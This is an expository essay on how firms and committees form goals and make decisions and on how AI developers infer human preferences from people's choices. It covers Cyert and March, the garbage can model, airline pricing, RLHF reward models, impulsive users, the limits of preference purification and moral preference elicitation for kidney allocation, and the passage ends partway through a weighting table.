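This rule never produces a cycle, because if both directors prefer A to B and B to C, both also prefer A to C. But it leaves the committee's preferences incomplete. The committee has no preference between launching and testing, and it doesn't rank them as exactly equal either. Suppose a supplier offers $10,000 off for launching now. Both directors prefer launching with the discount to launching without it, so if the committee ranked launching and testing as equal, it would prefer the discounted launch to testing. It doesn't, because the safety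 director still wants the tests.

In practice the committee sticks to whatever plan it already has, whether that is to launch or to test. Someone who inferred its preferences from its choices would conclude that it favours launching in the first case and testing in the second. Philosophers disagree about whether a trader could exploit such a committee.

### Goals by bargaining

Richard Cyert and James March, who had both worked with Herbert Simon in Pittsburgh, described the firm as a coalition in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers want different things from the firm, and they bargain over what they will get for staying. They get some of this in money, but much of it in promises about policy, such as keeping a research lab open or never running out of stock. These promises become the firm's goals, which are seldom put to a vote.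 Nobody makes sure that the goals are compatible, and often they aren't. For example, the sales department wants full shelves, while the finance department wants little money tied up in stock.

Cyert and March thought that firms live with these conflicts without fully resolving them. Each department works on its own part of the problem as if it were the whole. Goals take the form of targets, as in satisficing, and a firm can often meet several targets at once when it could not maximise several quantities together. Managers also attend to different goals at different times. A factory might smooth production in spring because the plant has complained, then accept rush orders in autumn because customers have, without anyone comparing the two aims. In good years the firm pays most members a little more than it would take to keep them, and this slack hides the conflicts until a bad year.

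A firm like this searches for new options when it misses a target, rather than constantly. It looks first for solutions close to the symptom and to what it already does. If sales fall short, managers examine the sales force and the price list before they ask whether customers still need the product. They stop at the first remedy that brings sales back to the target, and if nothing works, they lower the target.

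Cyert and March tested the theory on a department of a large store that set its ordinary prices by dividing an item's cost by 0.6 and rounding to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost the store $12 would sell for $19.95. Using this rule, they predicted 188 of 197 prices to the penny. Demand plays no part in the rule, but it may still have served the store well, since a mark-up that has lasted for years could be close to the best one. The test shows how the department set its prices, but not how much money the method cost it.

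### The garbage can model

Cyert and March's firm has goals, even if they conflict. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, went further and described organisations whose goals are vague, whose members don't understand how the organisation works, and whose decision-makers come and go. They drew mainly on seven studies of universities, but thought the description fitted part of what almost any organisation does.

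Cohen and colleagues describe decisions as the product of four more or less independent streams, rather than the textbook sequence in which a problem comes up, people look for solutions and then they choose. Problems are whatever concerns people, from pay to status to a quarrel at home. Solutions are somebody's product and often exist before anyone has a use for them, as when an organisation buys a computer for the payroll and then looks for other uses for it. Participants come and go as their time allows. Choice opportunities are occasions on which people expect a decision, such as a hiring round or an expiring contract. The model treats each opportunity as a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have at the time.

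The researchers turned the idea into a computer simulation with ten choices, 20 problems, ten participants and 20 time periods. One choice and two problems enter in each of the first ten periods. Every problem needs a certain amount of energy, and a choice needs as much energy as all the problems attached to it put together. In each period the program does the following:

1. It attaches every active problem to whichever choice open to it is closest to completion, meaning the one with the smallest gap between the energy it needs and the energy people have already spent on it.
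2. It sends every participant to the closest choice that he or she may take part in.
3. It multiplies the participants' energy by 0.6, a number that stands for how good the available solutions are, and adds the result to each choice's running total.
4. If a choice's total now covers what it needs, the organisation makes the choice, which solves any problems still attached.

An organisation can therefore make a decision in three ways: by resolution, when it works on the attached problems until it has solved them; by oversight, when it decides before any problem arrives; or by flight, when it decides because the problems have left.

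To see how flight works, suppose a department is hiring a lecturer, and three problems are attached to the decision: workloads, office space and an old feud. Each problem needs 2.2 units of energy, so the decision needs 6.6. All ten people together supply 3.3 in one period. Then a curriculum review opens with no problems attached yet, so it is closer to completion than the hiring decision. All three problems move to the review, and so do the people. The hiring decision now needs no energy and already has 3.3, so the department hires someone. The feud is still unresolved, and the same ten people will face it again next period in the curriculum review.

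Cohen and colleagues ran 324 versions, varying the workload, the distribution of energy, who could take part in which choice, and which problems could attach to which choice. On average the organisations failed to make only one of their ten choices, but left 12.3 of the 20 problems unsolved. These are the percentages of choices that resolved problems:

| Workload | Any problem can attach to any choice | Important problems can attach to more choices | Each problem has one choice |
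| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% |
| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% |

Lack of capacity cannot explain these figures. The participants always had 66 units of usable energy, and the problems needed a total of 22 units under a light load, 44 under a moderate load and 66 under a heavy load. Much of the energy went to the wrong place at the wrong time. Tying each problem to a single choice helped to solve problems, but they waited longer for attention and decisions usually took longer. Important choices were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones. In organisations with a hierarchy, 86% of the important choices that came up early were made by flight or oversight, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones.

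The simulation's results depend heavily on its rules. The simulated participants have no goals and cannot refuse to follow a problem from one meeting to the next, and a single number, 0.6, represents the stream of solutions. The political scientists Jonathan Bendor, Terry Moe and Kenneth Shotts argued in 2001 that the program has little to do with the theory it is supposed to represent. It does show that timing and attention alone could produce an organisation that decides nearly everything and solves less than half of its problems. Fieldwork would be needed to find out how many real organisations work this way.

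### Finding out what you want

*Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (March, 1978) describes rational choice as involving guesses about both future consequences and future preferences. Earlier research on bounded rationality had dealt mainly with consequences. But a hospital that signs a ten-year contract, for example, also has to guess what its priorities will be in year eight.

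Cohen and colleagues had already suggested that some organisations discover their preferences by acting more than they act on existing preferences. A foundation might pay for evening reading classes because a school offers it a cheap room. Two years later, the trustees notice that they most value the company the classes give to isolated people, and they start looking for other projects that do the same. If someone had asked them at the outset to state the foundation's objective, they would have sincerely but wrongly said literacy.

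A sceptic could say that the trustees are only making up a reason for what they have already done. It is hard to tell this apart from a real discovery from outside, and the trustees may not know themselves. One sign of a real discovery would be the trustees giving up something they valued because of it, for instance closing a successful reading class because nobody stayed to talk afterwards.

### Airlines, supermarkets and football teams

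None of this proves that firms lose money because of how they make decisions, since proving it would require estimating what a better decision would have earned.

*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) examines how a large US airline sets fares, using the airline's own sales, forecasts and pricing code for about 300,000 flights on 470 routes. The airline splits the decision between two departments and an algorithm. The pricing department files a menu of possible fares, the revenue management department forecasts demand, and the algorithm sets how many seats to sell at each fare, holding some back for passengers who may pay more later. The algorithm treats each flight as if there were no others, does not account for competitors' prices, and lumps all future demand together as if the airline would never revisit the decision.

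By the airline's own estimates, the lowest fare on the menu was too low in 98% of cases, and a higher one would have increased revenue despite losing some passengers. If a flight has plenty of empty seats, the algorithm sells them at that lowest fare. The revenue managers know this and compensate by exaggerating their forecasts, which exceed actual demand by 15% on average. This makes the algorithm hold back more seats, which raises prices. After this correction, 38% of flights still sell at too low a fare.

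Hortaçsu and colleagues simulated what would happen if the pricing department deleted the low fares. Revenue fell by 5% and the number of seats sold by almost a quarter, because the department was then relying on demand models that are themselves wrong. The revenue managers could gain less than 1% by changing how much they exaggerate, and only by exaggerating over 50% more. Both departments want the airline to make money and neither can do much better on its own, yet together they set prices that no sensible person would choose if setting them alone.

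A single decision-maker with accurate forecasts would earn the airline 14% more, at least on the routes with one or two flights a day that the researchers could simulate. But even for the smallest flights, choosing the fares and the seat allocation together means searching more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and Natan accepts in Walsh (2023), *Researchers peer into the black box of airline pricing*, that the airline could not implement the solution in practice. She suggests that it may also keep some fares low to build loyalty or avoid the attention of regulators. Whether the airline's current process is a failure also depends partly on whose benefit counts. With a single decision-maker, the benefit to leisure travellers, measured as what they would be willing to pay minus what they do pay, would rise by 8%. The benefit to business travellers would fall by 23%, and the combined benefit to the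 airline and passengers would fall by 6%.

*Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2019) found that most American food, drugstore and mass-merchandise chains charge nearly the same prices in all their stores, although customers in some places are much more sensitive to price than in others. The paper estimated that this costs the median chain $16 million a year in profit. Uniform pricing may also raise the prices that poorer households pay relative to richer ones. People in the industry mostly explained the practice by managers' inertia and concern for the brand's image. Other economists have suggested that uniform prices soften competition between chains, or that chains cannot measure demand in a single store accurately enough to set a better price there. If either suggestion is right, the true loss is smaller than $16 million.

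Football offers a cleaner test, because the goal is hardly in doubt. An American football team has four attempts, or downs, to move the ball ten yards. On the fourth it can kick, either for three points or to drive the opponent back, or it can "go for it" and risk giving up the ball on the spot. Romer (2005), in *Do Firms Maximize?*, used the first quarters of 732 games from 1998 to 2000 to estimate the value of having the ball at each point on the field. The value V of a situation is the average of

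points scored before the next situation + B · V(next situation),

where B is 1 if the team keeps the ball and −1 if the opponent gets it.

On fourth down two yards from the goal line, teams kicked a field goal in all nine cases Romer studied, although he estimated that trying for a touchdown was worth more. A field goal is almost certain to bring three points. A try for a touchdown brings seven points about three times in seven, so it also averages three. But a failed try leaves the opponent two yards from its own goal line, whereas after a score the opponent receives a kickoff and starts from a much better position. Taking field position into account, Romer valued the try at about 3.7 points and the kick at 2.4, a difference that adds about three percentage points to the chance of winning.

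Altogether, teams faced 1,068 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average, and they kicked on 959 of them. Ordinary caution can't explain this, because a game ends in a win or a loss, so a coach who maximises expected utility should maximise the chance of winning, however much he hates losing. Romer considered whether coaches, owners or fans might dislike watching their chances drop during the game. To explain some of the kicks, they would have to mind a drop about three times as much as they enjoy an equal rise. The other possibility was that coaches wanted to win but misjudged how. Romer proposed testing this by seeing whether coaches kicked less often as data and computing power spread, since that would reduce mistakes but leave a taste for safety unchanged.

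Coaches did change, but slowly. The *New York Times* began publishing automatic verdicts on fourth-down decisions in 2013, but attempts rose sharply only towards the end of that decade. Teams now go for it far more often than they did in Romer's sample, which by his test suggests that coaches had been making mistakes. It's also possible that fans and owners who had seen the numbers stopped blaming coaches for failed attempts, which would have made going for it safer for a coach who had understood the odds all along.

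### Does competition weed out bad decisions?

If competition closes firms that stray too far from maximising returns, as Milton Friedman argued, none of these habits should last.

Football teams remained too cautious for decades, even though football ought to be a good case for this argument. Head coaches earned about $3 million a year, more than a fifth of them lost or left their jobs each year, and every team could watch what every other team did. Virgil Carter, a former professional quarterback, and Robert Machol had published evidence of the same excessive caution in 1978, two decades before the games Romer studied.

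Part of the reason is that the mistake is hard to see in the results. Romer roughly estimated that better fourth-down decisions would raise a team's chance of winning by 2.1 percentage points, or about one extra win every three seasons. Luck alone typically moves an average team's record by two wins in a 16-game season. An owner who looked only at wins and losses would need about 140 seasons to be reasonably sure that the bolder strategy was better.

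A decision close to the best one also tends to earn almost as much. Say an item costs a chain $3. In one store a 1% price rise loses 2.5% of sales, and in another it loses 3%. The most profitable price is the cost multiplied by e/(e − 1), where e is the percentage of sales lost, which gives $5.00 in the first store and $4.50 in the second. If the chain charges $4.75 in both, it gives up less than 1% of its profit on the item in either store. That loss would matter only if a rival were almost as profitable. Larger errors are more dangerous, and competition seems to work better against them. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found that differences in average prices between chains roughly match what profit-maximising chains would charge.

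Airlines also don't lose passengers to a competitor with a better pricing method if they all price in much the same way. Hortaçsu and colleagues collected job advertisements and found that all the major US airlines, the low-cost carriers and the recent start-ups divide pricing between the same departments. Hotels, cruise lines and car-hire firms do too. Airlines also have to publish their fares through shared reservation systems, which limit how many fares a menu can hold.

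Friedman's argument is therefore most convincing for large, frequent and visible errors in markets where firms differ. It is much weaker for universities and foundations, which can survive for decades without making a profit. Even where it holds, it concerns only financial returns. Two health insurers might treat doubtful claims differently and both stay in business. Their survival would not show which of them treats sick people as it should, or whether the directors of either company had ever agreed on what that means.

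## How AI systems infer what people want from their choices

The directors of a health insurer may never agree on how to treat doubtful claims, so they can't give an AI system a utility function to maximise. Someone deciding alone would also struggle to write down her utility function. Developers usually address this with reward inference, estimating a person's utility function from their behaviour or feedback so that an AI can act on it. Reward inference is a form of revealed preference, except that the developer also has to specify how people's choices differ from what they want.

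### From choices to a reward

Reward inference has four steps:

1. The developer collects choices, such as which of two videos people watched or which of two answers they rated higher.
2. The developer assumes a model of the chooser, which is a formula linking how much people want an option to how likely they are to pick it.
3. A program finds the utilities that make the recorded choices most likely under that formula.
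4. The developer trains a system to produce whatever has the highest estimated utility, which machine-learning researchers usually call its reward.

Real people don't pick the same option every time, so few developers assume a perfect maximiser in the second step. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the most common assumption is Boltzmann rationality, a noisy version of the rational-agent model. The probability of choosing option c is

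P(c) = exp(β · U(c)) / Σ exp(β · U(c′)),

where U is expected utility and the sum runs over all the options. If β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. In between, they make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would cost them more. With β at 1, a person picks the better of two options 73% of the time if it is better by one unit, and 95% of the time if it is better by three.

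For two options, and with β set to 1, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Choices depend on the product of β and the utility gap, so they cannot be used to estimate either one separately. Setting β to 1 therefore only fixes the unit of utility.

Chatbot developers use this formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, called the reward model, gives every answer a score r, and training adjusts it to reduce the average of

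−log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

This penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points below. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers with high scores, usually while limiting how far its behaviour can change. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, applies the same formula to the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 87% used some form of utility maximisation.

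The formula has limits even for people who choose carefully. It implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever other options are available, so it can't describe Amartya Sen's guest, who takes a slice of cake when there are two but not when there is only one. Many systems also add up rewards moment by moment. Keeping a promise can't add to the total unless the description of each moment includes the promises made earlier.

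### When the chooser acts on impulse

Suppose a woman opens a video app every evening and picks either a celebrity clip (A) or a documentary (B). She picks the clip 80% of the time. According to the Bradley–Terry formula,

U(A) − U(B) = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39,

so a system that maximises her estimated utility will play her clips every evening. But she picks the clips on impulse, and whenever she thinks about it she would rather have watched the documentary.

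More data won't correct the mistake. The estimate of 1.39 has a standard error of 0.25 after 100 evenings and 0.025 after 10,000, so it becomes more precise but stays wrong. If the app instead asked her to choose a week ahead and she picked the documentary 80% of the time, the same formula would give a gap of −1.39. The formula allows only for random mistakes. It assumes that people pick the option they like better at least half the time, so it can't describe someone who usually gives in to the other one.

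Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of such a user. They divide her into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and they treat the reflective self's preferences as her own. She watches one item after another. While she is still interested, each item is worth v to her on average, and watching it costs her W, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing. After each item she is still interested with probability q. But with probability p the item appeals to her impulsive self, and then she watches the next one whether she is interested or not. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Her average session length T and average utility S are

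T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session she wants and the second covers the part after she has had enough. If S would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

For example, suppose v is 1.3, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so that she stays interested for ten items on average. The platform can then change its content in different ways:

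| Content | Moreishness (p) | Average session | Average utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0 | 10 items | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 11 items | 2 |
| Much more moreish | 0.75 | 13 items | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, not moreish | 0 | 13 items | 3.9 |

A platform that measures only session length can't tell the last two rows apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, sessions lengthen until p reaches 0.75. Just beyond that point the user quits, and the average session drops from 13 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this could explain why heavy users sometimes announce they are deleting their accounts.

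Moreish content isn't always bad for her, because she may also enjoy it more. If v rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to p, her utility climbs from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching 0 when p is about 0.87. Her sessions keep getting longer, from 10 items when p is 0 to 11 when p is 0.5 and about 16 when p is about 0.87.

The platform in this model is designed to make its users happy and earns nothing from keeping them watching. It harms them only because it treats watching as evidence of wanting to watch. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't estimate how many users watch more than they want to, but their model shows that good intentions and plenty of data are not enough to protect people from this mistake.

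### Values or errors?

The platform could try to correct for impulse. Suppose it assumes that the woman makes some of her picks on impulse, that those picks always go to the clip, and that the formula describes the rest. Its estimate then depends on how many impulsive picks it assumes:

| Assumed share of impulsive picks | Share of her other picks that go to the clip | Estimated U(A) − U(B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
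| None | 80% | 1.39 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 20% | −1.39 |

All four rows predict that she will pick the clip 80% of the time, so watching her for longer can't show which one is right.

The problem is much more general, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Together they produce a policy π, meaning what the person does in every situation:

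p(R) = π.

Even if an AI knows a person's policy perfectly and can learn nothing more by watching, every possible reward function still fits, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into that policy. Without further assumptions, the AI also can't guarantee that its loss will be small. Whatever it does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward function.

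Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No pair of planner and reward can be much simpler than the policy itself, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. But three absurd pairs are almost as simple as that:

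- The person wants nothing and just follows the policy.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and fails every time.

A program for any of these explanations needs to contain little beyond the policy. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a reasonable explanation from its exact opposite. For example, a man who wants to save for retirement but spends too much behaves just like a man who wants to end up poor and is bad at it. The second explanation puts one minus sign in front of the reward and another inside the planner, so its program is barely longer.

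Armstrong and Mindermann argued, but did not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is probably more complex than the absurd ones, since it would have to specify how strong every bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. Their results assume a programming language in which steps such as adding a minus sign are short. But in any such language, the problem of opposites remains even if their conjecture about complexity is false.

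People often agree about what others want and when others are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions because they include judgements about what is reasonable.

### Adding assumptions, adding evidence and asking

One response is to give the AI a list of known biases to look for. Some researchers have estimated people's goals together with biases such as short-sighted planning or overvaluing the present. However, the AI will interpret any bias missing from the list as a preference. Others have tried to learn the biases from data while assuming that people are close to noisily rational, which is also a normative assumption.

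*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes a broader assumption called resource rationality, that people make sensible use of limited time and computing power. This would count against the explanation that the man is trying to become poor, since he would be using his mind to defeat his own aims. It would also lead an AI to give more weight to choices people thought about for longer. But it does not rule out the explanation that a person wants to do exactly what they do, because such a person would make no mistakes and barely have to think. An AI would also need limits on what people can plausibly want, which no theory of how they think can provide.

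Return visits may be better evidence of what users want than long sessions are. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this is because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But a return visit shows only that the user expects to gain something. The platform also has to assume that real users open the app after some thought and not out of habit.

The AI could also ask the woman with the clips what she wants, which would probably work well because she knows what she regrets. But even the order of the questions can change people's answers about their own values. Answering is also a behaviour, and politeness, poor memory or a wish to look better can affect what people say. To learn from answers, an AI needs a model of how people answer questions, just as it needed a model of how they choose. Asking is often the best available method, but it relies on the normative assumption that people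 know what they want and will say so.

### What language models assume about people

A language model might already have suitable assumptions, since its training text contains much about how people behave. In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested this by giving five models 9,831 choices between gambles from the choices13k dataset and asking which gamble a participant would pick. The table shows how closely the predictions matched two things when the models reasoned in writing before answering. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

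| Model | Correlation with the gamble that pays more on average | Correlation with people's actual choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |

People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with the gamble that paid more on average. Part of the difference between the models and people arises because the models gave one answer per problem, while the human data record how a group split. But the pattern also held when the researchers asked the models what share of people would choose each gamble. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo picked the gamble with the higher average payoff much less often, and it sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to people's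 actual choices.

The second experiment was closer to reward inference. The models saw 47 decisions in which someone had picked one group of sweets over others, and judged how strongly each decision suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. People who did the same task in an earlier study ranked the decisions almost exactly as Bayes' rule would if it assumed a Boltzmann chooser (a correlation of 0.98). GPT-4o's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.97. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, its ranking correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with the best rational model's (0.74).

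These models overestimated how rational others are, just as people do. That makes the error hard to catch. If an assistant concludes that the woman with the clips must love celebrity news, a human rater who sees the same record will probably find that reasonable.

Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and later studies have mostly tested something slightly different. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) used language models, including GPT-4, in place of human participants in experiments on business operations. On average the models looked more rational than the people, but in a forecasting task this depended on the market. When demand was stable, people reacted too strongly to the latest sales figures, and the models overreacted less. The models were less rational than people when demand was unstable. The best response to a forecasting error was then 0.94 on the study's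 scale, and people scored 0.89, while the models scored between 0.26 and 0.71.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that reason before answering tend to maximise expected gains in their own choices unless told otherwise. Such models might also predict that people will do the same, though a system can correctly predict choices that differ from its own.

### Is there a consistent chooser inside?

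All these methods assume that people have consistent preferences underneath their mistakes. Many behavioural economists assume the same when they judge which policies would make people better off. They try to work out what someone would have chosen without those mistakes, an approach critics call preference purification.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that people often have no true preference underlying their choices. In one of their examples, from a 1990 experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and then decided whether to sell it valued it at $7.12. Although it's hard to see why owning a mug for a few minutes should more than double its value, that doesn't make either figure the true value and the other a mistake.

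Infante and colleagues also imagine a man called Joe who eats in a cafeteria. He takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit if the fruit is. To find Joe's true preference, a behavioural economist would ask what he would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues call this improved Joe "SuperReasoner". He knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. But he may still have no reason to rank one above the other, because that knowledge doesn't determine how much health the enjoyment is worth. If he then takes whichever is at the front, he has not reasoned badly. An economist who insists that he has a fixed ranking is assuming that his preferences are complete.

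Preference purification, they argue, treats a human being as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. Psychologists have explained the shell in detail, but nobody has explained how the inner agent would work. If the slow, reflective part of the mind evolved later, as an aid to older and faster processes, there is no particular reason why it should have its own complete set of preferences, as the inner agent would need to. Kleinberg and colleagues' reflective self is such an inner agent, since every item has a definite value for it.

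The objection is strongest when people have no settled view. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake, and that a model with two selves may suit a drug user who keeps trying to quit. The woman who regrets her clips most evenings seems closer to the drug user than to Joe. A system that sees only people's choices can't tell whether someone is like her or like Joe.

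Defenders of purification reply that they don't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On this view, purified preferences are those that meet a standard of coherence, whether or not any process in the person's head produces them. This answers the psychological complaint, but coherence alone doesn't determine which preference to change. When Leonard Savage found that his two answers to the Allais paradox conflicted, he changed one from D to C, though changing the other from A to B would have made him just as consistent.

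Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, which they call regularisation. An adviser who needs a single figure for the mug can settle on $5, provided she treats it as a convenient simplification rather than a discovery about the student. A developer could treat a reward model the same way, and would then have to take responsibility for the figures it produces instead of saying that the user's choices revealed them.

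### Alternatives to satisfying preferences

An AI system can also change the preferences it is measuring. Suppose the video app learns which thumbnails the woman finds hardest to resist, and her share of clips rises from 80% to 95%. The estimated gap more than doubles, from 1.39 to about 2.94 (ln 19), so the app appears to be satisfying a stronger preference. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference the system has induced is not the same as helping someone flourish. Its standard is an informed commitment that the person endorses on reflection and can still revise. An assistant that did everything its user asked could still fail this standard if it gradually made her less able to change her mind.

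An obvious fix is to aim for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts this as a partial solution, since it works when preferences change because people learn something. This approach gives no clear answer when values change for other reasons, such as taking up a new way of life or getting used to bad conditions. The later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones, and somebody has to decide which should count.

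The paper therefore proposes that AI systems aim to meet the standards appropriate to their social role. For narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people can usually say how much they would pay for better quality, and an estimated reward may work well. A general assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. It would not assume it knows what the user wants, or apply a preference from one setting to another without good reason. When the user faces a hard choice between very different options, it would help her understand them without pretending to know which is best. It would put her values ahead of her immediate requests, let those values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people. With the woman and her clips, it might ask whether she'd like a limit on weeknights, and then let her decide.

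The paper argues that human feedback already works partly like this. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally want it. Their ratings are therefore evidence about a standard, so the usual description of the method as matching people's preferences is misleading.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems represent values in more detail than a preference ordering does. A preference ordering records that someone ranks honesty above convenience, but not that she does so because honesty makes trust possible. It also treats a craving, a fashion and a lifelong commitment alike. The paper's "thick" models of value would record what a value is for and how it relates to others, and would distinguish values from passing wants. An assistant with such a model could learn that a user who asks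 about health means vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. The paper concedes that these models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

Few researchers had taken up the idea by 2024, the last year Smart and colleagues covered. Only 3% of the papers they read described values thickly, as part of people's social lives, while 66% described them thinly. Those figures are rough, because two people reading the same paper agreed on this question only 53% of the time. The readers agreed 80% of the time on whether a paper specified whose values it meant, and 91% of papers did not. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* and also found definitions that varied or were missing. They suggest treating alignment as a continuing process between people and AI systems, which would at least allow for values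 that change.

AI companies have started writing down the values they want their models to have. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic tells them not to serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests. It judges whether users should rely on Claude for a task partly by whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them, so a user cannot override the company's own rules. Both companies therefore want their models to do more than satisfy whatever preference a user expresses.

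Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values-as-text" and object that a document in ordinary language need not specify what a value is or how to reason about one. Vague principles can fail in new situations, so developers have to keep patching them. For example, a moderation system with a rule against slurs might ban members of a minority who use a slur among themselves to make it less hurtful. A more rigid format would also have problems, because its designer would have to decide in advance what counts as a value.

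Critics can also object that all these alternatives give someone the authority to overrule people's choices. Economists have relied on preferences partly to avoid judging how others should live, and that restraint protects people whose idea of a good life is unusual. Sugden has argued that people may want those who act for them to respect their choices even when they know those choices depend on context. Role standards raise the same worry, since social norms can be oppressive. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* responds that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards, but agreeing on them may be as hard as combining people's preferences.

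Even with an agreed standard, developers would have to teach it to the system, largely through examples of human judgement. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the results. Developers also have people or other models compare pairs of answers against a standard, and fit a reward to those comparisons. The recorded choice is the same whether a rater picks an answer because it is helpful or because it sounds confident. To tell these cases apart, a developer again needs assumptions about how people make mistakes, this time when judging an assistant rather than choosing a video.

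## Teaching an algorithm who should get a kidney

Far more people need a kidney transplant than can get one, and no medical fact settles whether a 30-year-old should come before a 70-year-old. To study how an algorithm could make this value-laden decision, researchers ask people to choose between imaginary patients, estimate a utility function from the answers, and simulate what a matching program would do with it. This kind of reward inference is usually called moral preference elicitation.

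These are research studies, not current allocation policy, which the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network sets in the United States. AI can also help with allocation without modelling anyone's moral views. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), for example, uses national registry data to predict whether anyone among the first 100 patients in line will take a deceased donor's kidney. Unlike a ranking of who most deserves a kidney, researchers can check this prediction against the outcome.

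### From answers to weights

Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange looks for swaps in which each donor gives to another pair's patient. Several countries use algorithms to find these swaps, and most exchanges give some transplants more weight than others. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues complain that committees often set these weights in an ad hoc and opaque way. They tried to estimate weights from the public's judgements instead.

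The researchers first asked 100 people to name four patient characteristics that an allocation policy morally should consider and four that it should not. The three most often named as ones to consider were age (80 for, 10 against), health problems linked to behaviour (53 to 5) and other health problems (44 to 9). The instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its count.

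The researchers then made up eight patients by combining two ages, two drinking habits before diagnosis and two states of health. Another 289 people saw all 28 possible pairs and chose who should get the only available kidney. From these 8,092 answers, the Bradley–Terry formula produced a score for each patient:

| Age | Drinks | Other health problems | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 1.000 |
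| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The predicted share of people who would choose one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of the two scores. The healthy young drinker should be chosen over the healthy older patient who rarely drinks in 0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070), or about 60%, of choices. The scores reflect how often people prefer a patient, not how strongly. The top patient's score is more than four times the next one's because few people passed that patient over, which doesn't mean that saving the top patient is four times as important.

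Later studies describe patients by more features and give each feature a weight. Here is one comparison with weights made up for illustration:

| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life gained | 0.08 per year | 10 | 20 |
| Dependents | 0.7 each | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 0.1 per year | 5 | 3 |
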